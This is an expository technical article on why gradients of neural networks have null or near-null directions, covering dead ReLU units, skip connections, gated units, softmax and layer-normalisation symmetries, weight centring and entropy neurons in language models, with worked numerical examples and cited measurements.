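In Arnekvist and colleagues' analysis, a unit is almost never active if its bias is far below zero relative to the length of its weight row, and almost always active if its bias is equally far above zero. Always-active units are the simplest case of what Bushnaq and colleagues call synchronised units, which switch on and off together.

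### Rank drops in later layers

The Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so at any single input its rank is never higher than the rank of any factor. The Gram matrix combines many inputs, and the direction that is flat at an earlier layer can differ from one input to the next. A rank drop in the Gram matrix of one layer's Jacobians therefore does not always produce a rank drop in the Gram matrix for every earlier layer, although Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that it must.

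A null direction at a hidden layer does not always produce one at the input. For example, let a network with two inputs have h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and F = h₁ + h₂. The gradient of F with respect to h is always (1, 1), so (1, −1) is a null direction at h. The gradient with respect to x is (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), depending on which units are active. No non-zero vector is orthogonal to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so there is no null direction at x. For independent standard normal inputs, the Gram matrix at x has eigenvalues 3/4 and 1/4.

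It does carry back where the step between the layers is linear. If both inputs are positive, both units are active, so F equals x₁ + x₂ and (1, −1) is also a null direction at x. More generally, if h = Wx and the gradient at h stays within an r-dimensional subspace, then the gradient at x, which is Wᵀ times the gradient at h, stays within a subspace of at most r dimensions. The same holds over any number of linear steps.

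A null direction also carries back through ReLU units if it lies along the axis of a single unit. If the later layers do not depend on hⱼ, then bⱼ(x) is zero at every input, so Dⱼⱼ(x)bⱼ(x) is also zero and the row wⱼ drops out of the gradient as if the unit were dead. A null direction that mixes several units, such as (1, −1), generally does not carry back, because D(x) can switch off one unit and leave the other on.

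A narrow first layer guarantees null directions in the pixels, but a narrow second layer guarantees them only in the activations it reads. Suppose the digit network's 1,000 first-layer units feed a second layer of 50. The first-layer activations then have at least 950 null directions. At any one image, the Jacobian with respect to the pixels has rank at most 50, so at least 734 pixel directions are flat. These flat directions change between images because the set of active units changes. The gradient jumps by a multiple of wⱼ when first-layer unit j switches. If at least 784 units with generic weights switch, and each affects the output where it switches, no pixel direction is null.

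### Skip connections

Many deep networks add a block's input to its output, so the block computes y = x + G(x) instead of G(x). The added x is called a skip connection. The gradient at x is then

∇F(y) + J_G(x)ᵀ ∇F(y),

where J_G is the Jacobian of G and ∇F(y) is the gradient at the block's output. If v is a null direction of G, the second term is orthogonal to v. The dot product of v with the full gradient is therefore v · ∇F(y), which is zero at every input only if the layers after the block also ignore v.

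For example, suppose G computes its output from the two units of the earlier example, so that v = (1, −1, 1) is a null direction of G. If the first entry of G's output is always 0 and the network's output is y₁, then the network's output is x₁ and its gradient is (1, 0, 0). The dot product of this gradient with v is 1 rather than 0, so the relation no longer holds once the skip connection is added.

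Transformers have skip connections around their attention blocks and around their feed-forward blocks, which contain the hidden units discussed here. Dead units in a feed-forward block therefore do not by themselves create null directions in the residual stream. *Dead Directions* (2026) finds that in the feed-forward blocks of current language models, the skip connection passes a dead dimension on regardless of the block's weights. To remove a direction and so create a fixed relation, the block would have to write back an exact negative copy of it on every input. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) did find units that respond to particular tokens and write updates pointing away from those tokens, but such units only weaken a direction on certain inputs.

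*Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) considers a related problem with weights. A network's outputs don't determine the outgoing weights of units whose incoming weights are all zero, or of units that duplicate each other. A skip connection gives each such unit its own input, which keeps it active on at least some data and makes duplicates differ.

### How units die

A ReLU unit dies when training moves its boundary past all the data. For example, a unit with one input x between 0 and 1, weight 1 and bias 0 can die in one gradient step. If it is trained on the example x = 1 with target 0, using half the squared error as the loss, its activation is 1 and the derivative of the loss is 1 with respect to both the weight and the bias. A gradient step of size η therefore changes the weight to 1 − η and the bias to −η. At η = 0.1, the pre-activation at x = 1 is 0.8, so the unit is still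 active there. At η = 0.6, the pre-activation is 0.4x − 0.6, which is positive only above x = 1.5, outside the input range. At η = 1, the weight is 0 and the bias is −1, so the unit is inactive for every input.

After such a step, no example in the data can move the weights back, because the slope of ReLU is zero on all of them. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, argue that this is why dead units accumulate. Training noise keeps moving the weights of live units, and some of these units become inactive, at which point their weights stop moving. To test this explanation, they trained small networks on 10,000 images of digits. Far fewer dead units accumulated when they replaced the usual training noise with Gaussian noise, which also moves the weights of dead units. In a ResNet-18 image classifier with 3,904 units, trained on CIFAR-10, the number of inactive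 units rose suddenly early in training, and few recovered. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger penalties on the weights all increased the number of inactive units.

Negative biases can also kill units. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes networks whose biases drift downwards during training until almost no input activates any unit. The paper also considers a one-layer network with 2k hidden units and no biases, trained on inputs with a single non-zero entry. It proves that a learning rate of 1 or more deactivates every unit on those inputs, whereas at 1/k or less each input still activates at least one unit. Momentum, which adds a share of earlier steps to each new one, can carry a unit past its best setting and into the dead region. Arnekvist and colleagues show that momentum makes the parameters oscillate, and in their experiments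 shrinking the target values killed more units only when they trained with momentum.

Dead units can sometimes recover during training. A first-layer unit that is dead on the training data receives the same inputs at every pass, so gradient steps cannot revive it. A deeper unit can become active again because its inputs change as the earlier layers train. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that dead ReLU units are common at individual training steps but rarely stay dead throughout training. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (2018) adds that some units that appear to be dying are only slow to train, because they are active on few examples and so receive few updates. A count of dead units taken partway through training can include both temporarily dead and slow-training units.

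Researchers have more recently studied how the optimiser can cause dead units in large language models. Muon, which many developers now use for hidden weight matrices, makes the singular values of each matrix's update about equal, but the rows of the update, one per unit, can still differ in length. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Aurora* that a row with very small recent gradients also gets a small update if the matrix is reasonably well conditioned, so a unit that has been learning slowly tends to keep learning slowly. When they rescaled the rows of each update to equal length, the dead units disappeared in all their training runs.

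### GELU and gated units

Most current language models do not use plain ReLU units. GELU multiplies the pre-activation z by Φ(z), and SiLU multiplies it by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both are smooth approximations of ReLU with no flat region. At z = −5, the slope of GELU is about −0.000007 and that of SiLU is about −0.027. A unit that stays at such values adds a small multiple of its weight row to the gradient, where a ReLU unit would add nothing. Exact null directions therefore become near-null directions, and the remaining gradient along them is much larger with SiLU than with GELU.

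With GELU and SiLU, a small activation does not imply a small gradient. At z = 0 both functions return 0, but their slope is ½. SiLU has zero slope only near z = −1.28, where its output reaches its minimum of about −0.28. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, count a GELU or SiLU unit as dead if its activation stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on all their data. A unit whose pre-activation stays near zero would meet this definition while passing about half of the incoming gradient back to its input. The definition suits questions about how much a unit contributes to the next layer, but it cannot establish a null or near-null direction.

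Current models also tend to use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums after applying a nonlinearity to one of them. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used version is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. Its units compute

h = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x).

By the product rule, the gradient of h is a combination of w_gate and w_up, so each unit contributes two rows to the span. A gated layer therefore needs half as many live units as a plain ReLU layer to cover the input space. With 784 inputs, 1,000 units and generic weights, 392 live gated units are enough. A null direction appears only when at least 609 gated units are dead, compared with 217 plain ReLU units.

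Exact death is still possible if the gate uses ReLU, because both terms of the gradient vanish when the gate is closed. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, train models of this kind with a penalty on the activations and reach over 99% zero activations with little loss of performance. *BitSparse* (2026) measures 92.7% zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, a language model that uses squared ReLU. Both figures describe sparsity, the share of zeros at a typical token. Different tokens can activate different units, so a model in which every unit is active on 7% of tokens would be 93% sparse and have no dead units.

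### How many units are dead in trained models

The best-known measurements are of OPT, a family of ReLU language models now mainly of historical interest. Voita and colleagues ran models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia text, code, mathematics, law and other text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the units were never active. Nearly all the dead units were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Later measurements used other definitions of a dead unit, so the shares below are not directly comparable.

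| Model and source | Data | Definition of dead | Share dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B, Voita and colleagues | over 20 million tokens | never active | above 70% in some early layers |
| OPT-6.7B, Singh and Sajjad | five question-answering and classification datasets | activation always 0 | 23.4% in the first layer, 0.2% in the middle layer |
| Phi-2 (GELU), Singh and Sajjad | same | activation always within ±0.1 | 21.5% in the first layer, 0% in the middle layer |
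| Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5 (SiLU), Singh and Sajjad | same | activation always within ±0.1 | at most 0.05% in the first layer |
| Rnj-1 (gated GELU), Dewulf and colleagues | four sets of web text, code and mathematics | very small updates and activations | 1.1% of all units |
| Laguna-XS.2, Dewulf and colleagues | same | same | 28.6% in the first layer |

Voita and colleagues did not determine whether their silent units can never activate or respond only to patterns too rare to appear in the data. If tokens were independent, a unit that stayed silent on 20 million of them would be active on fewer than about one token in 7 million, with 95% confidence. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the true upper limit is higher. Singh and Sajjad's SiLU figures suggest that dead units are rare in SiLU models, although their test would count a unit as live if it always stayed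 at the point where SiLU's slope is zero.

Dewulf and colleagues made the most recent measurements, on two models trained with Muon. They kept the weights fixed and accumulated weight gradients over 1,000 steps. They counted a unit as dead if both of its weight rows had less than 1% of the average share of the resulting update and its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median. In Rnj-1, 5,633 of 524,288 units were dead on web text, most of them in the first ten layers. Over 99% of the dead units were the same across all four datasets, so they were unlikely to be specialised for one type of text. The researchers call the results preliminary, partly because they knew of no Muon-trained model with both public weights and public training data, and partly because after training, dead units are harder to distinguish from units that represent stable features.

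Their definition has some bearing on input gradients. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight row is the signal at the unit's pre-activation times the input. In an ungated unit, the same signal multiplies that row in the loss gradient, while a gated unit has a separate signal for each of its two rows. Persistently small weight gradients therefore suggest that the unit contributes little to the loss gradient. But signed gradients can cancel when accumulated, so a unit with a small total could still have a strong signal on individual inputs. In the later layers of Rnj-1, Dewulf and colleagues found units with small updates and large activations. Their second condition excludes these units from the count.

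Even the high rate of dead units in Laguna-XS.2 is too low to produce null directions by itself. Its first feed-forward layer has 8,192 gated units, of which about 5,850 are live, and these supply about 11,700 weight rows. The layer has fewer than 8,192 inputs, so unless the live rows are strongly dependent, it still responds to every direction of the residual stream. The skip connection would also carry forward any direction that the layer missed.

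## Symmetries of the output layer: softmax and layer normalisation

The null directions in hidden layers depended on the values of the weights, but softmax and layer normalisation produce null directions whatever the weights are. Softmax returns the same probabilities when every logit rises by the same amount. Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 and many other transformers apply to each block's input from the residual stream, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, so adding the same amount to every entry doesn't change the result. In both cases the null direction comes from a symmetry, a change to the input that leaves the output unchanged.

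### The symmetry rule

Suppose adding any multiple of v to the input leaves the output unchanged, so F(x + tv) = F(x) for every input x and number t. The derivative of the left-hand side at t = 0 is v · g(x) by the chain rule. The left-hand side is constant in t, so this derivative is zero and v is a null direction. The converse, proved earlier, also holds on the whole input space.

In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) prove a more general rule for network weights. If a smooth family of transformations leaves the loss unchanged, the loss gradient is orthogonal to the direction in which the transformations begin to move the weights. The proof also applies to inputs, because it does not depend on the variables being weights. The paper considers three families, written here for a vector θ or for its two parts θ₁ and θ₂.

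| Symmetry | Transformation | Direction orthogonal to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | θ becomes θ + α(1, …, 1) | (1, …, 1) |
| Scale | θ becomes αθ | θ |
| Rescale | θ₁ becomes αθ₁, θ₂ becomes θ₂/α | (θ₁, −θ₂) |

Only translation symmetry gives a null direction, because only its direction is the same at every point. Scale symmetry gives a relation whose coefficients are the entries of θ, as in the earlier example x₁/x₂.

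The two kinds of relation also differ in their second derivatives. For a null direction v, the matrix of second derivatives H satisfies Hv = 0, so the gradient g stays the same however far the input moves along v. Under scale symmetry, Kunin and colleagues find Hθ + g = 0 instead, so doubling θ halves the gradient.

The difference also affects training. A gradient step changes θ by −ηg, so if g is always orthogonal to a fixed v, v · θ keeps its initial value whatever the step size. Under scale symmetry, the step is orthogonal to θ only at its starting point. By Pythagoras, ‖θ − ηg‖² = ‖θ‖² + η²‖g‖², so each step lengthens θ, and the length is conserved only in the limit of infinitely small steps. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives such conservation laws from a single identity, which also covers transformations that change the loss in a known way.

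### The loss gradient at the logits sums to zero

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax formula by exp(c). The factor appears in the numerator and in the denominator and cancels:

exp(ℓᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ + c) = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

The all-ones vector, written **1**, is therefore a null direction of every class probability, and of the cross-entropy loss, as functions of the logits.

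The loss gradient can also be computed directly. If the true class is m, the loss is

L = −log pₘ = −ℓₘ + log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

The derivative of the first term with respect to ℓₖ is −1 when k is the true class and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second term is exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), which is pₖ. So the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where y has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. The entries of p and y each sum to 1, so the entries of p − y sum to zero.

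For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) if the first class is true and (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) if the second is. The derivative for a wrong class is the probability of that class. *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why fine-tuning has little effect on wrong tokens that already have low probability.

There are no other null directions at the logits. If v · (p − y) is zero for every p, then v · p always equals vₘ. As the probability of class k approaches 1, v · p approaches vₖ, so vₖ = vₘ. This holds for every k, so all the entries of v are equal.

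The entries of the gradient with respect to the logits sum to zero for the loss and the probabilities, but not for the logits themselves. For example, the gradient of ℓ₁ is (1, 0, 0), which sums to 1. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged, so logit gradients can be manipulated without changing what a network predicts.

### The gradients of the probabilities also sum to zero

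A separate relation holds because probabilities add up to one. Since p₁ + … + p_K = 1 at every input, the gradients of the K probabilities must add up to the zero vector. At the logits both relations appear in the same Jacobian. The derivative of pᵢ with respect to ℓⱼ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when i = j and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise, which for p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives

| | ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ | ℓ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
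| p₂ | −0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| p₃ | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

Each row of the softmax Jacobian sums to zero because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and each column sums to zero because the probabilities add up to one. These are separate facts even though the matrix is symmetric, and only the row sums concern an input direction.

The gradients of the softmax outputs with respect to an earlier input can be linearly dependent even when no direction in that input is null. Consider a classifier with one input x and two classes, with p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and p₂ = 1 − p₁. The slopes of p₁ and p₂ are ¼ and −¼ at x = 0, and they sum to zero at every x. The single input direction is still not null, because both probabilities change with x.

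The column relation still holds after backpropagation through any number of layers, so it applies to gradients with respect to pixels. In a two-class image network, the gradients of the two class probabilities are exact negatives of each other. A saliency map that takes absolute values of these gradients is therefore identical for both classes on every image, so comparing the two maps shows nothing about how the classes differ.

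### Through the last weight matrix

The logits usually come from a linear map, ℓ = Wh + b, where h is the last hidden vector, with d entries, and W has one row per class. By the chain rule, the loss gradient at h is Wᵀ(p − y). Its dot product with a direction v is

v · Wᵀ(p − y) = (Wv) · (p − y).

The vector Wv lists how much a unit step along v raises each logit. If the step raises them all by the same amount c, then Wv = c**1**. The dot product of p − y and Wv is then c times the sum of the entries of p − y, which is zero, so v is a null direction of the loss.

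No other direction is. Write u for Wv and move h along v. The loss then has slope Σₖ pₖuₖ − uₘ, and this slope itself changes at the rate

Σₖ pₖuₖ² − (Σₖ pₖuₖ)²,

which is the variance of the entries of u when class k has probability pₖ. Along a null direction the slope stays at zero, so the variance must be zero. Softmax gives every class a positive probability, so the variance can be zero only if the entries of u are all equal. A direction v is therefore null for the loss exactly when Wv is a multiple of the all-ones vector. The multiple can be zero, in which case no logit changes at all.

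Take three hidden units and three classes, with biases of zero and

| W | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ℓ₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third unit raises all three logits equally, since W(0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1). At h = (1.946, 0.693, 0) the logits are 1.946, 0.693 and 0, whose exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so p is again (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Setting h₃ to 5 adds 5 to each logit and leaves p as it was. With the first class true, the loss gradient at h is

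Wᵀ(−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) = (−0.3, 0.2, 0).

The third entry of the loss gradient is zero for any h and any true class. W is invertible, so no hidden direction leaves all three logits unchanged. The third entry of every logit gradient is 1, so ranking units by logit gradients alone would place h₃ among the most influential, though it has no effect on the prediction.

Subtracting the average row of W from each row gives a general lower bound on the number of null directions. The subtraction leaves the loss gradient Wᵀ(p − y) unchanged, because it removes only the average row times the sum of the entries of p − y, which is zero. The K centred rows add up to zero, so at most K − 1 of them are linearly independent. The loss gradients at the d-dimensional h therefore span at most min(d, K − 1) dimensions, and every direction orthogonal to that span is null.

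| Hidden entries d | Classes K | Largest span of the loss gradient | Guaranteed null directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 512 | 10 | 9 | 503 |
| 2,048 | 1,000 | 999 | 1,049 |
| 768 | 50,257 | 768 | 0 |

In the ten-class network, 502 of the 503 directions leave every logit unchanged if W has full rank. The remaining one changes all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

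### Language models and raw inputs

The last row of the table has the dimensions of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). A null direction v at the input to its unembedding would have to raise all 50,257 logits by the same amount c. This gives 50,257 equations in 769 unknowns, the 768 entries of v and c itself. Unless the token rows are specially arranged, the only solution is zero. Training could arrange them so that some direction nearly satisfies the equations, but the number of tokens does not guarantee a null direction in the way that a small number of classes does.

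In an image classifier, where K is often smaller than d, the relation still seldom gives a pixel direction that is null on every image. The exception is a classifier with no hidden layer, where W acts directly on the pixels. With 784 pixels and ten classes, such a classifier has at least 775 independent pixel directions that are null on every possible image. With hidden layers, a pixel direction v is null on every image only if J(x)v = c(x)**1** at every image x, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the logits. At any one image at least 775 independent directions are still flat, but they change from image to image, as with a narrow second layer.

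The third hidden unit in the example shows how little of the output layer's symmetry may remain at the input, even in a favourable case. The unit's axis is null at h, which has the same effect on the layer below as one dead unit. The digit network with 1,000 first-layer units would need 217 dead or equivalent units in that layer before the remaining weight rows left any pixel direction null.

### Layer normalisation subtracts the mean

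Layer normalisation acts on the vector at one token position:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ**1**)/σ + β.

Here μ is the average of the entries of x, and σ is the square root of their variance plus a small constant ε, which prevents division by zero. The learned vectors γ and β rescale and shift each entry, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

Adding c to every entry of x raises μ by c but leaves x − μ**1** and σ unchanged, so the all-ones direction is null for every output of layer normalisation. For example, with γ all ones, β zero and ε negligible, both (3, 0, 0) and (8, 5, 5) become (1.41, −0.71, −0.71).

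In a pre-norm transformer, where every block normalises its input before using it, the all-ones direction is null at every layer of the residual stream. A block's output is y = x + G(LN(x)), so adding c**1** to x leaves the update G(LN(x)) unchanged, while the skip connection carries the shift into y. Each later block passes the shift on in the same way, until the final layer normalisation before the unembedding removes it, leaving the logits unchanged.

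This relation is stronger than the one from softmax because it applies to each logit gradient as well as to the loss gradient. It also applies to each token position separately, so a prompt of 1,024 tokens has 1,024 independent null directions at each layer. The page *further comments* in the documentation of TransformerLens, a library for examining the internals of language models, describes the effect as "essentially just decreasing d_model by one", where d_model is the number of entries in the residual stream. It adds that the reason for removing this dimension is unclear.

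The position of the normalisation determines which vector has the all-ones direction as a null direction. The original transformer was post-norm, meaning that it normalised the sum x + G(x) after each block. The all-ones direction is then null for that sum, but not for the vector that the next block reads, which has been scaled by γ and shifted by β.

Just after the mean subtraction and division, by contrast, the entries of the normalised vector always sum to zero, so the data never vary along the all-ones direction. The gradient along that direction can take any value, as can the gradient with respect to a dead ReLU unit's activation.

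### Rescaling gives no fixed direction

Dividing by σ creates a second symmetry. If ε is negligible, multiplying x by any positive number leaves LN(x) unchanged, so x · g(x) = 0. The coefficients of this scale relation are the entries of the residual vector x, so they vary with the input. For example, the flat directions of layer normalisation are the combinations of (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) at x = (3, 0, 0), and the combinations of (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0) at x = (0, 3, 0). Only multiples of (1, 1, 1) are flat at both points.

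For the logits, the scale relation generally holds only at the input of the last normalisation, whereas the mean relation holds throughout the stream. Doubling x at an early block gives 2x + G(LN(x)), so the block's update has half its former weight relative to x, and the final normalisation cannot undo this change.

RMSNorm, used in LLaMA and many later models, drops the mean subtraction and divides x by the root mean square of its entries. A common shift therefore changes the output. For example, (3, 0, 0) becomes (1.73, 0, 0), but adding 5 to each entry gives (8, 5, 5), which becomes (1.30, 0.81, 0.81). The only flat direction at x is x itself, which differs from token to token, so RMSNorm provides no fixed null direction.

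Even a relation that changes with the input could cause errors in gradient-based methods. When a patch points along the residual vector, the derivative through the normalisation is zero, although a large patch in that direction may reverse the vector. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether this explains the errors of attribution patching. They replaced σ with a constant in each normalisation layer of GPT-2 Small in turn, fine-tuning the model as they went. On 480 prompts about which of two people receives an object, attribution patching was no more accurate than in a model fine-tuned with its normalisation intact. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. At least in this model, most of the error comes from other nonlinearities.

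### Centring the weights

Neither symmetry affects the predictions, so an analyst can remove the weight components that act only along the all-ones directions. The functions in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* do this in three places.

| Weights | What is subtracted | Effect on the model | With RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing weights, which add to the residual stream | the all-ones component of what they write | none | not valid |
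| Reading weights, after the library has merged γ into them | the all-ones component of what they read | none | not valid |
| Unembedding | the average token row | logits change, probabilities do not | valid |

The first two operations rely on the mean subtraction in layer normalisation. With RMSNorm, the mean of the residual stream affects the output, so removing it would change the model. The third operation relies only on softmax. It would fail if a model applied a nonlinear function such as tanh to each logit before softmax, because a common shift would no longer cancel.

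Centring the unembedding changes the logit gradients but not the loss gradient. In the three-unit example, the average row of W is (⅓, ⅓, 1). Subtracting it from every row changes the first row, which is the gradient of the first logit, from (1, 0, 1) to (⅔, −⅓, 0), while the loss gradient is still (−0.3, 0.2, 0). The third column becomes zero, which removes the misleading influence of h₃. The first logit now has a negative derivative with respect to h₂, because a centred logit measures a class's score relative to the average class.

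Two researchers can therefore report different logit gradients for what they regard as the same model. This can happen in practice because older TransformerLens code centred the weights whenever it loaded a model, while the new interface in version 3 keeps the published weights unless the user asks for processing. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that with processing switched on, the logits no longer match those of the Hugging Face version.

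The average row that centring removes may depend little on the training data. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is (p − y)hᵀ, and each of its columns sums to zero. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) points out that, under plain stochastic gradient descent, the column sums of the last weight matrix therefore keep their values from random initialisation. Weight decay shrinks them towards zero. The Adam optimiser can change them because it scales each entry of the gradient separately. Sharing W with the input embedding, as many language models do, can also change them. The softmax output does not push the average row towards a particular value in any of these cases.

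### Entropy neurons

Besides its exact null directions, the unembedding W may map other directions almost to zero, and the model can still make substantial use of these. Entropy neurons, for example, are units in the last feed-forward block whose output weights are large but point in directions that barely change any logit through W, yet they change how confident the model is.

The mechanism depends on the division in the normalisation layer. Suppose the final vector has two entries and we divide it by its length, as RMSNorm does up to a constant factor. Suppose also that the unembedding gives one token the logit 4x₁/‖x‖ and the other the logit 0, so x₂ has no weight in either. At x = (3, 0) the length is 3, the logits are (4, 0), and the first token has probability 98.2%. At x = (3, 4) the length is 5, the logits are (2.4, 0), and the probability falls to 91.7%. The second entry lowers the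 model's confidence by increasing the length, without adding directly to either logit.

The direction (0, 1) is an exact null direction of the unembedding, but not of the function that includes the normalisation. At (3, 4), the derivative of the first logit along it is −0.384. At (3, 0), the derivative is zero because the length does not change to first order there. A researcher who froze the length before differentiating would get zero at both inputs and wrongly conclude that the direction is null. In general, if v is a null direction of W, the derivative along v vanishes only where the residual vector has no component along v or where the normalised logits are all zero.

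*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that trained models use this mechanism. Earlier researchers had found the units in GPT-2 and suspected that they regulate entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens, but had not explained how. Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for units with large output weights whose effect is nearly uniform across the vocabulary. Such units were likely to be useful in some other way, because they kept large weights despite weight decay without directly affecting the prediction. To measure uniformity, Stolfo and colleagues computed the effect of each unit's output weights on every logit, normalised these effects, and took their variance. Apart from the normalisation, the variance is zero exactly when Wv is a multiple of the all-ones vector.

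To find out how, they replaced a unit's activation with its average value and measured the absolute change in the loss. They did this once with the normalisation free to change, which gives the total effect, and once with σ held at its original value, which gives the direct effect. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen units. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it.

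Stolfo and colleagues then computed the singular values of the unembedding, which give the length of Wv for 768 mutually orthogonal unit directions v. The values fall sharply to near zero at about the 755th, leaving about a dozen near-null directions. All six entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. The all-ones direction cannot explain this, because the researchers had first centred the writing weights, which removed that component from every neuron's output.

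They hypothesise that dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, helps create the near-null subspace by encouraging redundant weights. Of two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in dropout, the one trained with it had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. This result supports the hypothesis but isn't conclusive, because it comes from one pair of small models.

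The same pattern appears in other model families, but its strength varies. Stolfo and colleagues measured the share of an entropy neuron's effect that passes through the normalisation scale. This share is one minus the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect.

| Model | Share of effect through the scale |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B, Phi-2 | about 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B, Gemma 2B | about 30–40% |

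LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, which confirms that the mechanism depends on the division and not the mean subtraction. The lower figures for Pythia and Gemma mean that much of these units' effect still passes directly through the unembedding.

The effect on confidence can be large. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once, so that the model could predict the second copy with high confidence. When they kept the strongest entropy neuron from rising above its average level in the first copy, the entropy of the predictions in the second copy fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raised the loss where the model was right and prevented large losses where it was confidently wrong, which Stolfo and colleagues interpret as hedging.

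Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium by replacing σ with a constant. The three strongest entropy neurons were the same before and after the change. Fixing any of them at its average activation raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the altered one. The replacement kept the mean subtraction, so it left the all-ones null direction in place and removed only the response to length. With σ constant, directions that the unembedding ignores are null at the last layer.

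The altered model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of the entropy neurons fully explains these changes. Fine-tuning also complicates the explanation, because the neurons had less effect even in a control model fine-tuned with its normalisation intact.

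Entropy neurons are easy to miss because common tools hold the scale constant. An early article in the Transformer Circuits Thread set layer normalisation aside because it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", but entropy neurons act through that scaling. Direct logit attribution divides a component's output by the recorded σ and multiplies the result by the unembedding. By this measure, entropy neurons have almost no effect. Baroni and colleagues found that the size of this approximation's error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small averaged 49% of the true direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The error was zero in the model without a variable scale.

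Later studies have narrowed what entropy neurons explain. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions further trained to follow instructions. The two differ in confidence but share most of their entropy neurons, with similar weights, so these neurons cannot account for the difference. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats the mechanism as calibration of the output distribution, separate from what a model computes when it states its confidence in words.

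*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that entropy neurons have smaller output weights than other units in Llama-3-8B, whereas in GPT-2 they have larger ones. The argument from weight decay therefore does not apply to Llama-3-8B. The study instead selected units by how uniformly they affect the logits and by the share of their output that falls in the near-null subspace. Both criteria measure only how the unembedding acts on a unit's output. Testing whether that output affects the model's predictions also requires letting the normalisation scale change in response.

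## Why the gradient of a single logit is not fixed by the model's predictions

In the three-class example, a hidden unit that raised all the logits equally appeared in every logit gradient but had no effect on the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret use the same fact to argue against explaining a classifier with logit gradients at all. A network can add any function of the input to all its logits, not just a constant or the activation of one unit.

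### The argument

Let f₁, …, f_K be a classifier's logits, and let g be any differentiable function of the input x. A second network has logits fᵢ(x) + g(x).

1. At any one input, g(x) is a single number added to every logit, so softmax gives the same probabilities for both networks.
2. The loss gradient for class i is −∇fᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ. Adding g changes it by −∇g + Σⱼ pⱼ∇g, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The two networks therefore have the same loss gradients.
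3. Their logit gradients differ, because each ∇fᵢ becomes ∇fᵢ + ∇g.
4. Since g was arbitrary, the predictions place no limit on how much the logit gradients can differ.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". This conclusion also assumes that if two networks make the same predictions at every input, the explanations of those predictions should be the same. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance and use it as one of the axioms behind integrated gradients.

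The usual training loss compares probabilities with target probabilities, and even the software functions that accept logits apply softmax internally. Lerma and Lucas (2023) make this point in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* to answer a possible defense of logit gradients, that the logits are the network's real output and softmax only displays them as probabilities. If that were true, they argue, training would have to compare the logits with target logits.

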